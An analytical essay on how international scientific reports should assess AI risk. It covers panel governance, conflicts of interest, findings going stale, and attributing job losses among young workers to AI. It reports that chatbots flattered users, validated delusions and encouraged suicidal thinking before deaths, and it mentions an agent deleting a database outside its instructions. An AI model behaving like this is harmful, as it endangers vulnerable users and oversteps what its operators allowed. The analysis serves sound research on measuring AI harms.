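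The annual report needed a permanent host, but no candidate seemed ideal. The OECD, whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, had the experience but would struggle to include China as an equal. The network of national AI safety institutes was new and included fewer countries than had met at Bletchley Park. The International Science Council had wider membership but depended largely on project funding.

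The UN then did nearly the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues had recommended. It set up a panel of scientists who report every year and need no government approval for their text. Pouget and colleagues had warned that such a panel might dilute the treatment of AI risk and still lack the legitimacy that government involvement brings. They doubted that an AI panel could copy the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments review but don't approve, because radiation science is fairly stable. The Council on Foreign Relations article explains that developing countries wanted a tenuous link through which governments could guide the panel, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

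There are now two annual reports by scientists and none approved by governments. The American vote doesn't clearly confirm the warning about legitimacy, because the United States objected to the UN dealing with the subject at all. A right to edit the text probably wouldn't have changed its position.

The two reports also overlap more than intended in the proposal. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. If both reports reach the same finding, that doesn't count as two independent confirmations.

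Governments can close down the UN panel, although they can't edit its report. The UN General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel at the session that opens in September 2027, about a year and a half before the members' three-year terms expire.

### Developers hold the evidence and employ the experts

Public weather services own most of the thermometers that climate scientists rely on, but in AI, the companies that build the systems hold much of the data and employ many of the people who can interpret it. A report needs these people's knowledge, but critics will question its independence if it includes them.

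Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Only two members of the panel are American, so at least two of the four must be from other countries. The limit on nationality therefore does little to contain the industry's influence.

Candidates for the panel had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep disclosing them. But Tucker and colleagues found no declarations in the July report. It names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. Even so, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

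Tucker and colleagues compare how other bodies handle conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues favor publishing the declarations and setting rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion. They also disclose that Virginia Dignum, one of the five co-authors, sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Readers can consider that when they weigh the criticism, and they should be able to consider panel members' interests when they weigh the panel's work.

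The European Union sets a stricter independence rule for its own panel, which advises its AI Office on enforcing the AI Act. A European Union regulation (2025) requires the experts to be independent of any AI system provider. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Strict independence makes sense because the experts can alert the regulator to a risk from a particular company's model.

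An assessment has more to lose from excluding company employees. It can instead let them explain how their company ran a test and correct mistakes in the draft, while someone else grades the finding. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a similar division for risk models, in which developers build a baseline and outside evaluators challenge it. They also insisted that no organisation should provide services to a developer and later audit it. A consensus-and-dissensus report could add one line beside each finding to list who withdrew from grading it.

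That doesn't solve the problem of evidence that outsiders never see. The first British-led report used only published sources and had no way of taking in confidential data. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries, which would collect data from several companies and remove sensitive details before passing it on. The workshop participants pointed to a precedent in aviation, where NASA runs a reporting system because companies hesitated to share safety data directly with regulators. An intermediary would still depend on what companies are willing or obliged to hand over, so the authors should record what they asked for and didn't get. Readers could then tell whether research was withheld or never done.

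A report's independence also depends on whose evidence it uses. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems and then relies heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". One of their examples is the estimate of how quickly the tasks AI can complete are getting longer. The panel cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, for data of this kind. METR isn't a developer, but it needs developers' cooperation to test models before release. Stating where each measurement comes from would let readers judge how much that dependence matters.

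### How fast the findings go out of date

BACC II, which assessed the Baltic climate, covered literature up to 2012 and was published in 2015, but for that subject the gap of about three years did little harm. Even in climate research, though, authors can no longer keep up with the literature. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, reports that the IPCC's first assessment cited 60% of the climate studies indexed in a large database, and the sixth only about 15%. Some of the drop may be because authors chose better papers, but they are also more likely to miss something important.

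Software can help writers get through the large number of papers. In one method, experts label a sample of papers as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from the sample to sort the rest. According to Al Khourdajie, such tools cannot yet judge the quality of a study or weigh conflicting results. Those tasks are most of the work in a consensus-and-dissensus report, so the tools save more time on the search than on the writing.

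For AI the delay is the bigger problem. The United Nations report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubled every four to seven months. With a doubling time of four months, 18 months of drafting allows 4.5 doublings, which is growth by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23. If the best system could complete a one-hour task when drafting began, the best system at publication could complete a 23-hour task.

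| Time elapsed | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (UN panel, first meeting to preliminary report) | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 12 months (one annual cycle) | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 18 months (the worked example) | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| 36 months (BACC II, end of literature to publication) | 512-fold | 35-fold |

These figures assume that the trend continues, which is uncertain, and a system that handles tasks 23 times as long does not pose 23 times the danger. But the calculation also leaves out the time after publication. Someone who reads the 18-month report a year after it appears is 30 months behind, and at the faster rate, systems would by then handle tasks about 180 times as long.

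To stay within a single doubling, authors would have to publish within four to seven months after they stop reading new literature. The UN panel finished its report in about three months. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and it left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) took about a year from the start of planning in February 2025. Neither schedule leaves room for anonymous outside review of every chapter followed by line-by-line approval.

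### Short updates, expiry dates and slow findings

The most common remedy is to publish short updates between the main reports. The UN panel can issue thematic briefs, and two "key updates" to the International AI Safety Report appeared in autumn 2025. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested that working groups within the UN panel report twice a year, and more often on urgent topics. The groups would release preliminary drafts immediately and final versions after consulting an expert committee.

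The newest evidence then gets the least checking. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the UN panel's briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than its annual report. An update should therefore carry lower grades than a reviewed chapter unless somebody has repeated the result. Otherwise an international report can present a company's announcement as a finding only a month later.

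Expiry dates take less work. The authors print a date beside a finding, after which they no longer vouch for it. A fixed date is crude, because the evidence may stay the same for eight months and then change a lot in a week when a new model appears. The workshop participants whom Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that changes in the evidence, not just the calendar, should trigger updates. Possible triggers include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, or the failure of an assumption behind the estimate. It would be sensible to print both the triggers and a date, so that the finding still expires if no trigger occurs.

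A claim about what current systems can do needs an expiry date, but a dated observation, such as a test result from March 2026, does not. Somebody also has to watch for the triggers. BACC's writers step down when a report is finished, so an AI report organized the same way would need a small permanent staff.

The third remedy is to publish slow and fast findings separately. Slow findings are about past events or things that change little, such as how many people lost money to a type of fraud in a given year, or how accurate earlier forecasts were. These can go into a large report every few years, with full outside review. Fast findings are about what current systems can do and how well safeguards work, and they belong in a dated bulletin two or three times a year.

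Publishing slow-changing findings in a large volume and fast-changing ones in a bulletin helps most, because the authors can then use their reviewers' time on findings that will last. The bulletin can carry expiry dates, and unscheduled updates can be kept for real surprises. But slow findings sometimes depend on fast ones. Suppose the large volume finds that a bank's telephone checks stop most fraud with cloned voices. If a bulletin later shows that new cloned voices pass those checks, the older finding needs a warning the same day, even though its own review isn't due for two years. When the authors write a slow finding, they therefore have to record which fast ones it relies on.

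## Showing that an effect exists and that AI caused it

A finding that AI has changed something, whether it appears in the large volume or the bulletin, needs evidence that the change occurred (detection) and that AI caused it (attribution). Climate researchers have methods for both, but AI researchers can use only parts of them, so a report on AI will probably contain more detected changes than changes attributed to AI.

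### Hasselmann's method

Because local temperatures are noisy, Hasselmann proposed in a 1979 paper that researchers use physics to predict a whole pattern of change, then look for that pattern in the observations. Different causes leave different patterns, which climate researchers call fingerprints. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would warm both.

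In its standard form the method is a regression:

observed change = (β₁ × expected pattern of cause 1) + (β₂ × expected pattern of cause 2) + … + natural variation

The observed change is a long list of numbers, such as the temperature of each region in each decade. The expected patterns are lists of the same length, which researchers get by running climate models with one cause switched on at a time. They multiply each expected pattern by a scaling factor, β, chosen to fit the observations best. They usually estimate natural variation from very long model runs without human influence. Hasselmann also gave more weight to places where natural variation is small. The Arctic warms the most, for example, but its temperatures also vary a lot, so it isn't necessarily the best place to look.

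Natural variation blurs the fit, so each scaling factor comes with an interval. An interval that lies wholly above zero means that natural variation alone is unlikely to have produced the match, and researchers then say they have detected that cause's pattern. If the interval also includes one, the response is about as large as the models predicted, which supports attribution. Three invented intervals show the difference:

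| Interval for β | Excludes zero? | Includes one? | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.2 | Yes | Yes | Detected, and about as large as expected |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Yes | No | Detected, but weaker than expected |
| −0.4 to 1.5 | No | Yes | Not detected, though the full expected effect is possible |

To attribute an effect to one cause, a regression must also include the other plausible causes, and whatever it leaves unexplained has to look like natural variation. When two causes have nearly the same pattern, many ways of dividing the effect between them fit the data about equally well. This is the main difficulty in attributing changes in jobs to AI.

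### The fraction of attributable risk

Climate researchers estimate how much a cause raised the probability of a single event, such as a heatwave. They compare P1, the event's probability in the world as it is, with P0, its probability in a world without the cause. The fraction of attributable risk is 1 − P0/P1.

Suppose fraudsters phone 10,000 bank customers in the cloned voice of a relative, and 30 lose money. They phone 10,000 similar customers with the same story in an ordinary voice, and 20 lose money. P1 is 0.003, P0 is 0.002, and the fraction is 1 − 0.002/0.003, or one third. About ten of the 30 losses are due to the cloning, although nobody can say which ten. The result depends heavily on the comparison group. If the second group happened to be unusually careful, and 25 customers in the first group would have lost money to an ordinary voice, the true fraction is only one sixth.

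Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen applied this method to the 2003 European heatwave. They concluded in 2004 that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a summer, which means a fraction of at least one half. Nobody can observe a Europe without greenhouse gas emissions, so they estimated P0 with a climate model.

### What AI researchers usually lack

AI researchers have no model of society that they can run with AI removed. They also tend to lack a long baseline, a known pattern of effects to expect, and a comparison group not exposed to AI.

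To judge whether something changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, researchers need to know how much it used to vary. But the years just before the release include the pandemic, when almost every data series on work, schooling and health was unusual.

Researchers do have a partial substitute for the expected pattern. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues built an index of how exposed each occupation is to AI, based on the share of its tasks that a language model could help people finish in half the time or less. The index shows where to look for an effect, but not its size or direction. If AI makes a service cheaper, firms may need fewer workers, or customers may buy so much more of it that firms hire more. Without an expected size, a scaling factor of one has no meaning, so researchers can copy the detection half of Hasselmann's method but not the check that supports attribution.

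Comparison groups are hard to find because almost anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. Researchers can compare more exposed occupations, such as programming, with less exposed ones, such as roofing, but these differ in many other ways. The groups also affect each other. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a warehouse job, programming loses a young worker and the comparison group gains one, which makes the gap between the groups look bigger.

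### The employment gap for young workers

One of the best-studied possible effects of AI is on the employment of young Americans in exposed jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which handles payroll for many American firms. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into fifths by the exposure index.

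Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. If it had grown as much in the exposed jobs as in the others, it would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of falling to 89%. Dividing 89 by 110 gives 0.81, which is the 19% gap that newspapers report. This gap is a shortfall relative to the less exposed jobs, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

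Several details fit an effect of AI. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving, a pattern one might expect if firms gave beginners' tasks to software. The decline was steepest in occupations where people use the chatbot Claude mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help them work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues nonetheless call their results descriptive and say they do not estimate a causal effect.

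A second sample, which goes back to 2018, helps show whether the gap is larger than ordinary variation. During the pandemic the most exposed fifth gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed, and by November 2022 it had lost them again. It has since fallen about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. This decline is larger than the only earlier swing in the record, which the pandemic caused, and it continued for more than three years after the pandemic gain had disappeared. That is enough to call the gap detected in these firms, though one earlier swing is limited evidence of how much variation is ordinary.

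It's much less certain that the gap is this large nationally. ADP's sample contains too many large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with a national survey for 2022 to 2024. The difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the survey, where the interval includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. Some of the missing young workers may have gone to firms outside the sample.

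Government records give some support for the direction of the change. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by L. C. Tucker, found that hiring of early-career workers dropped abruptly relative to that of older workers in the same industries when ChatGPT came out. But few firms can have reorganised their hiring around a product within weeks of its release, so something else that happened at the same time may have caused the drop.

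### Remote work, interest rates and education

Remote work is the most serious rival explanation. Beginners learn by watching colleagues and asking them questions, and both learning and supervision are harder at a distance, so a firm that has gone remote may prefer people with experience. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs exposed to AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) puts the rank correlation between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI at 0.77 across 683 occupations. The effects of the two causes are therefore hard to tell apart, because they have nearly the same fingerprint, in Hasselmann's terms.

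One study covered 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When AI exposure was tested alone, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with a fall of 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in the share of new hires who were juniors. For remote work alone, the fall was 1.7 to 1.9 points. With both in one regression, the fall associated with remote work was 1.4 to 1.6 points, while the fall associated with AI exposure was only 0.4 to 0.5 points.

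One objection is that Lambert and Schindler measured remote work more accurately than AI. Their remote-work index counts advertisements that actually offered remote or hybrid work, while their AI index relies on a language model's ratings of tasks. When two causes overlap, a regression tends to attribute the effect to the one measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the AI index would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain their result. They also showed that firms which advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted away from inexperienced workers. They could not run the same test for AI because they had no comparable data on which firms had adopted it. They explicitly do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

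Brynjolfsson and colleagues added the same remote-work measure to their own analysis. The table gives their estimates for workers aged 22–25, comparing employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The intervals are calculated from their standard errors.

| Other cause included | Difference in growth, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
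| Interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Education | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Remote work makes little difference here. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated Lambert and Schindler's regression on the payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect that differences in the data explain the different results. Lambert and Schindler took their data on hires mostly from online CVs and defined juniors by the seniority of the job, whereas the payroll study defined them by age.

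The most informative jobs for distinguishing the effect of AI from that of remote work are those that are fairly exposed to AI but can't easily be done from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and bookkeeping clerk. In the payroll data, young people's employment in jobs of this kind still grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. This is probably the best evidence that remote work doesn't fully explain the pattern. But it covers few occupations, because highly exposed jobs that people can't do remotely are rare.

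Controlling for education halves the estimate, and the interval then includes zero. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the comparison is partly between graduate jobs and other jobs. The regression can't show whether the control is appropriate. If the pandemic damaged young graduates' training, researchers should control for education and accept the lower figure. But AI may replace the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case the control removes part of the effect researchers are trying to measure.

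The Harvard economist David Deming suspects that remote work caused the decline in junior hiring, and his main argument is timing. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026), he points out that the junior share of new hires was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released. The New York Fed likewise found that youth unemployment began to rise before AI spread rapidly. Both observations show that something other than AI started the decline. They don't explain why the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI kept widening until mid-2026, and a second cause could have joined the first.

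Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) think the most plausible cause is the steepest rise in American interest rates in four decades, which began in March 2022. This explanation has become less convincing because the gap kept growing long after rates peaked. Tucker's paper still attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through mid-2025 to monetary policy.

### Graduate unemployment and the evidence from Europe

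If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, unemployment among them should have risen. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for such a rise in the summer of 2026, using the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22–25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August, when new graduates start looking for work, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. They also compared this group with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

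They found no spike and no significant rise relative to either group, even when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. They did find some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work is common.

This result and the 19% gap can both be true. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones, and total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. Graduates who can't get a job in an exposed occupation may take a different job, perhaps a worse one, so the unemployment rate would hardly change. The survey also contains few people in any narrow age group, so it could miss a moderate rise in unemployment. Fairlie and Wu's result is evidence against a large rise in unemployment, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect on which jobs graduates get.

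Evidence on pay also points away from AI. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earn less in occupations exposed to remote work, but found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

European results are just as mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found a 14% fall since 2022 in full-time employment of 20–24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations. Eurofound, an EU agency, found no confirmed disproportionate effect on the young across the 27 member states. It sorted occupations by how much people actually use AI in them and counted everyone aged 15 to 29 as young. The hiring rate for young people fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, while the rate for those aged 30 to 49 fell from 10.2%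 to 8.9%, a slightly larger proportional decline. Grouping everyone from 15 to 29 together could easily hide a problem that affects only people in their early twenties.

### Writing the finding

The gap is detected in the payroll sample. Its size in the whole economy is uncertain, and nobody has attributed a definite share of it to AI. Whether AI exposure still matters once remote work is in the regression is real dissensus, because competent researchers ran nearly the same test on different data and got different answers. There is also a knowledge gap, since neither side has data on which firms use AI, and how heavily, to set beside the data on remote work. A consensus-and-dissensus report could put it like this, with a confidence grade added:

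In a large sample of US firms that use the payroll company ADP, employment of 22–25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations fell 19% behind employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues). National survey data through 2024 show a much smaller gap, which may be zero. Researchers have not established how much of the gap AI caused. Lambert and Schindler find that AI exposure predicts little decline once remote work is taken into account, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that it still predicts a substantial one. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise unusually in summer 2026 (Fairlie and Wu).

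This wording leaves open whether AI is taking young people's jobs, because the cause of the gap has not been established. It would be wrong to write "AI has cut entry-level employment by 19%", which assumes that AI caused the gap, or "there is no evidence that AI affects young workers", which assumes that it didn't.

A weakness of the finding is that ADP provided the data, supports the Stanford laboratory where the study was done, and does not let the records be published. The laboratory releases monthly results by occupation, so outsiders can check the trend calculations but not the sample.

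### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Deaths linked to chatbots are single events, so a regression over many occupations can't show whether a chatbot caused them. The suspected cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them even when they are mistaken or ill. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering.

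Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint quotes messages in which the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help with a farewell note. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide for years. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut. He had posted conversations online in which ChatGPT agreed with his paranoid beliefs, including that his mother was plotting against him.

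Investigators of a suicide usually have to rely on people's memories of what was said to the victim, but in these cases they have a timestamped written record. The records show that a product used by hundreds of millions of people sometimes encouraged users in acute danger, despite its safeguards. A report can state this without a comparison group, because one authentic conversation is enough to prove that it happens. Its writers should still ask for the full record, since the family's lawyers and the company will each quote the passages that help them.

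The record can't show what Raine would have done without the chatbot. When a software agent acts outside its instructions and deletes a database, its log may be enough to establish the cause, because the agent did the deleting. But a chatbot's words could cause a suicide only through the person's decision, which many other things influence.

The cases also can't show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. Roughly nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. In October 2025, OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. At the world's average rate, around 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A few dozen known cases don't show whether the true number is above or below that.

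OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, which would be about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure is useful for planning safeguards, but it measures distress among users, not harm done by the product. People already in distress may turn to a chatbot because it is available at any hour.

To calculate the fraction of attributable risk, researchers would need two probabilities they don't have: P1, the probability that a person in severe distress who talks to a sycophantic chatbot dies by suicide, and P0, the probability for a similar person who doesn't talk to one. They would also have to decide whether the second person uses no chatbot or a less flattering one, because the risks may differ. A simple comparison of users and non-users would mislead if lonelier or more seriously ill people use chatbots more.

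Even a good estimate of the average effect wouldn't show whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death. A chatbot might persuade some people to get help and push others towards suicide. If the two effects cancelled out, P1 would equal P0 and the fraction would be zero, although the chatbot had contributed to some of the deaths. Conversely, proof that it contributed to one death would not show that it raises the suicide rate.

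A handful of cases is sometimes enough to show causation. In 1961 doctors linked the drug thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborn babies after seeing fairly few cases. Those defects were otherwise so rare that P0 was close to zero, which puts the fraction close to one. The same reasoning doesn't work for suicide, which is far too common.

Researchers could get better evidence from data that the companies hold, by comparing users who received a more flattering version of a model with users who received it later. Because deaths are rare, they would need data on a very large number of users, or they would have to measure an earlier warning sign, such as contact with a crisis line. Experiments can safely test one step in the proposed mechanism. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a personal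 conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. This makes the mechanism more credible, but it falls far short of showing that a flattering chatbot can contribute to a suicide.

A finding on the subject might read:

In several cases, conversation records show that chatbots validated delusions or encouraged suicidal thinking in users who later died. The records do not establish whether these people would have lived without the chatbot, or whether chatbot use raises or lowers the suicide rate.

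### Why incident databases don't measure frequency

Incident databases are a tempting source for anyone who wants a rate. The AI Incident Database collects reports that people submit, which editors check and group into incidents. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news coverage. Both contain far more cases than any one researcher could gather, and their annual totals are easy to chart.

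Those totals depend on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. Suppose a database lists 100 cases of some harm in one year and 200 in the next. The harm may have doubled, or it may have stayed at 2,000 cases a year while the share that reached the database rose from 5% to 10%. Nobody can tell which from the database alone. Reporting could well rise this way after a famous lawsuit, because journalists look for similar cases and families start checking phones.

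The share of harms that get recorded also differs by type of harm, so a chart of incidents by type partly reflects what journalists find interesting. A death with a chat transcript makes the news, but a job applicant rejected by a faulty program may never learn that a program was involved. Harms are also less likely to appear if they happen in countries with few technology reporters or are reported in languages the editors don't read.

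Incident counts can mislead even when reporting is good. One entry may represent a single death or a fraud with thousands of victims. Totals also don't account for how much AI is used. If incidents triple while use of AI grows tenfold, the risk per use has fallen.

NASA warns users of its aviation reporting system that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, and the US drug regulator gives a similar warning about its database of suspected side effects. Both agencies still use the reports to discover problems nobody had thought of, and then start studies that can measure them.

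A report on AI can do the same. An incident database can support a finding that a kind of harm has occurred, describe how it happened, and sometimes give a minimum number of cases once somebody has checked the entries and removed duplicates. A finding about a trend or a rate needs a source that would have recorded the harm whether or not it made the news, such as a repeated survey of fraud victims, death records, or reports that companies must by law file for every case above a fixed threshold.

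## Grading the evidence and the agreement

The sample finding on young workers still lacks a grade, so readers can't tell how far to rely on it. Climate researchers began using fixed terms for such grades around 2000. At the time, the IPCC's Working Group II, which assesses the effects of climate change, was asking how scientists could keep a slight disagreement from looking like a fundamental dispute. Some scales now grade the evidence and agreement behind a finding, while others give the probability of an outcome. Many misunderstandings come from confusing the two.

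### Four boxes

In 2000, Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote guidance asking IPCC authors to judge how much evidence there was for a finding and how far scientists agreed on it. Rating each as low or high gives four combinations. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, uses a similar scheme but renamed two of the combinations.

| Evidence | Agreement | Moss and Schneider | IPBES | Example |
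|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much | High | Well established | Well established | The air over the Baltic has warmed |
| Little | High | Established but incomplete | Established but incomplete | About one in six vertebrate pollinator species faces extinction |
| Much | Low | Competing explanations | Unresolved | AI exposure predicts fewer junior hires even after researchers account for remote work |
| Little | Low | Speculative | Inconclusive | Chatbots change the suicide rate |

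The IPBES labels fit a consensus-and-dissensus report well. "Unresolved" means that several independent studies contradict each other, which is dissensus. "Inconclusive" means that evidence is limited and major knowledge gaps remain.

IPBES also advises authors to restate a finding in terms of what researchers know before giving it a confidence label. Its pollinator assessment calls it "well established" that most insect pollinators have never had a global assessment. An AI report could similarly call it well established that nobody has measured whether chatbots change the suicide rate, which would tell readers more than labeling a claim about suicide "inconclusive".

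Four boxes are a coarse scale, though, since a large randomised trial and a small, careless one may both count as "little evidence" if each is the only study on its question.

### The IPCC's confidence and likelihood terms

The IPCC adopted a finer scale for its fifth assessment. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks report authors to judge evidence and agreement separately. They rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high.

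No formula converts the ratings for evidence and agreement into a confidence level. Two teams could assign different levels to the same ratings, although confidence should increase with evidence and agreement. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only those two terms and assign no confidence level. They should reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for findings on matters of major concern and explain why they are reporting them.

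Likelihood is a separate scale for the probability of an outcome:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both likely and very likely. IPBES, which borrowed this table, tells authors to start in the middle and move outwards only as far as the evidence supports. "About as likely as not" is a claim about probability, so authors can't use it to mean that they don't know. If they have a more precise estimate, such as 90–95%, they should give the numbers instead of the term.

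Mastrandrea and colleagues base how precisely a finding may be stated on what researchers know. If researchers can't tell whether an effect is positive or negative, report authors should describe the evidence and agreement without assigning a confidence level. If researchers know the direction but not the size, report authors can grade their confidence in the direction. With better evidence, they can give an order of magnitude, then a range. They should assign a probability to an event only if their confidence is high or very high.

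CCSP (2008), a public draft from the US Climate Change Science Program, says instead that experts can express judgments in all four of Moss and Schneider's boxes as subjective probabilities, as long as the question is specific and the ranges are wide enough. Experts then can't use vague words to avoid committing to a judgment. But readers would learn little from a range of 5% to 80% for some AI disaster, and campaigners on each side could quote the end they liked.

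Two more of the IPCC's rules are worth copying. For every graded finding, authors write a traceable account, a passage in the chapter explaining how they got from the studies to the grade. When one finding depends on another, they grade the two separately. Suppose a report finds that AI helps novices with laboratory work, and that more skilled novices would lead to more attacks. Good evidence for the first claim shouldn't raise the grade of the second.

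### GRADE and the strength of knowledge

Public health researchers use GRADE to rate the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations in healthcare, according to the encyclopedia entry *GRADE approach*. A report that makes no recommendations needs only the evidence rating, which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low.

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies are prone to bias, contradict each other or estimate the effect imprecisely, or if similar studies with less striking results probably went unpublished. They also lower it for indirectness, when the studies cover different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large.

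Indirectness is the most useful of these ideas for AI, because the system that was tested is often no longer the one people use. The starting levels are less useful, because few questions about AI have been studied in randomised trials.

Risk scientists grade the knowledge behind a probability. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this practice to people who test AI systems. An assessor might estimate a 25% to 50% chance that a model gives false information, then rate the knowledge behind that estimate as strong, moderate or weak. The criteria, from a 2009 paper by Roger Flage and Terje Aven, include whether the data are plentiful and reliable, whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether experts agree.

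Wilson and colleagues stress that "weak" is not a criticism of the assessors. A careful team with little data has weak knowledge, but its work may still be better than that of a team that has plenty of data and hides its assumptions.

### Which scale suits AI

The IPCC's confidence scale is the best main scale for grading findings on AI. It was designed for a mixture of observations, experiments, models and expert judgment, which is what AI assessors have, and it doesn't automatically give a low grade to findings that no trial has tested. It also grades evidence and agreement separately, so papers that share one company's data can agree closely and still count as limited evidence.

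The main weakness of a confidence scale for this purpose is that "low confidence" doesn't tell readers whether researchers disagree or have barely studied the question. Report writers should add "unresolved" or "inconclusive" to any finding with low confidence or none. GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating make a good checklist for the traceable account.

Reports should rarely use likelihood words, because researchers can seldom attach a well-founded probability to an effect of AI, and many don't report how uncertain their measurements are. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of fairness in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the time, results had no estimate of variability. Forecasts are an exception because they are usually probabilities. A strength-of-knowledge rating helps readers tell whether a forecast of 10% was calculated or guessed.

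### Marking the type of source

A grade hides where the evidence came from, which matters when the companies under assessment produce so much of it. Each source in a finding could carry one of four marks:

- **Peer-reviewed study.** Independent researchers read it before publication. In AI it may describe systems that are already out of date.
- **Preprint.** Anyone can read it, but no journal has yet accepted it. Much of the best AI research appears this way first, so the mark is no reason to lower the grade.
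- **Developer's report.** The company knows its system better than anyone else does and has an interest in the result. Outsiders often can't repeat the test.
- **Government test.** The testers have no product to sell and may get access to models before release. They may also depend on the developer's cooperation and withhold details for security reasons.

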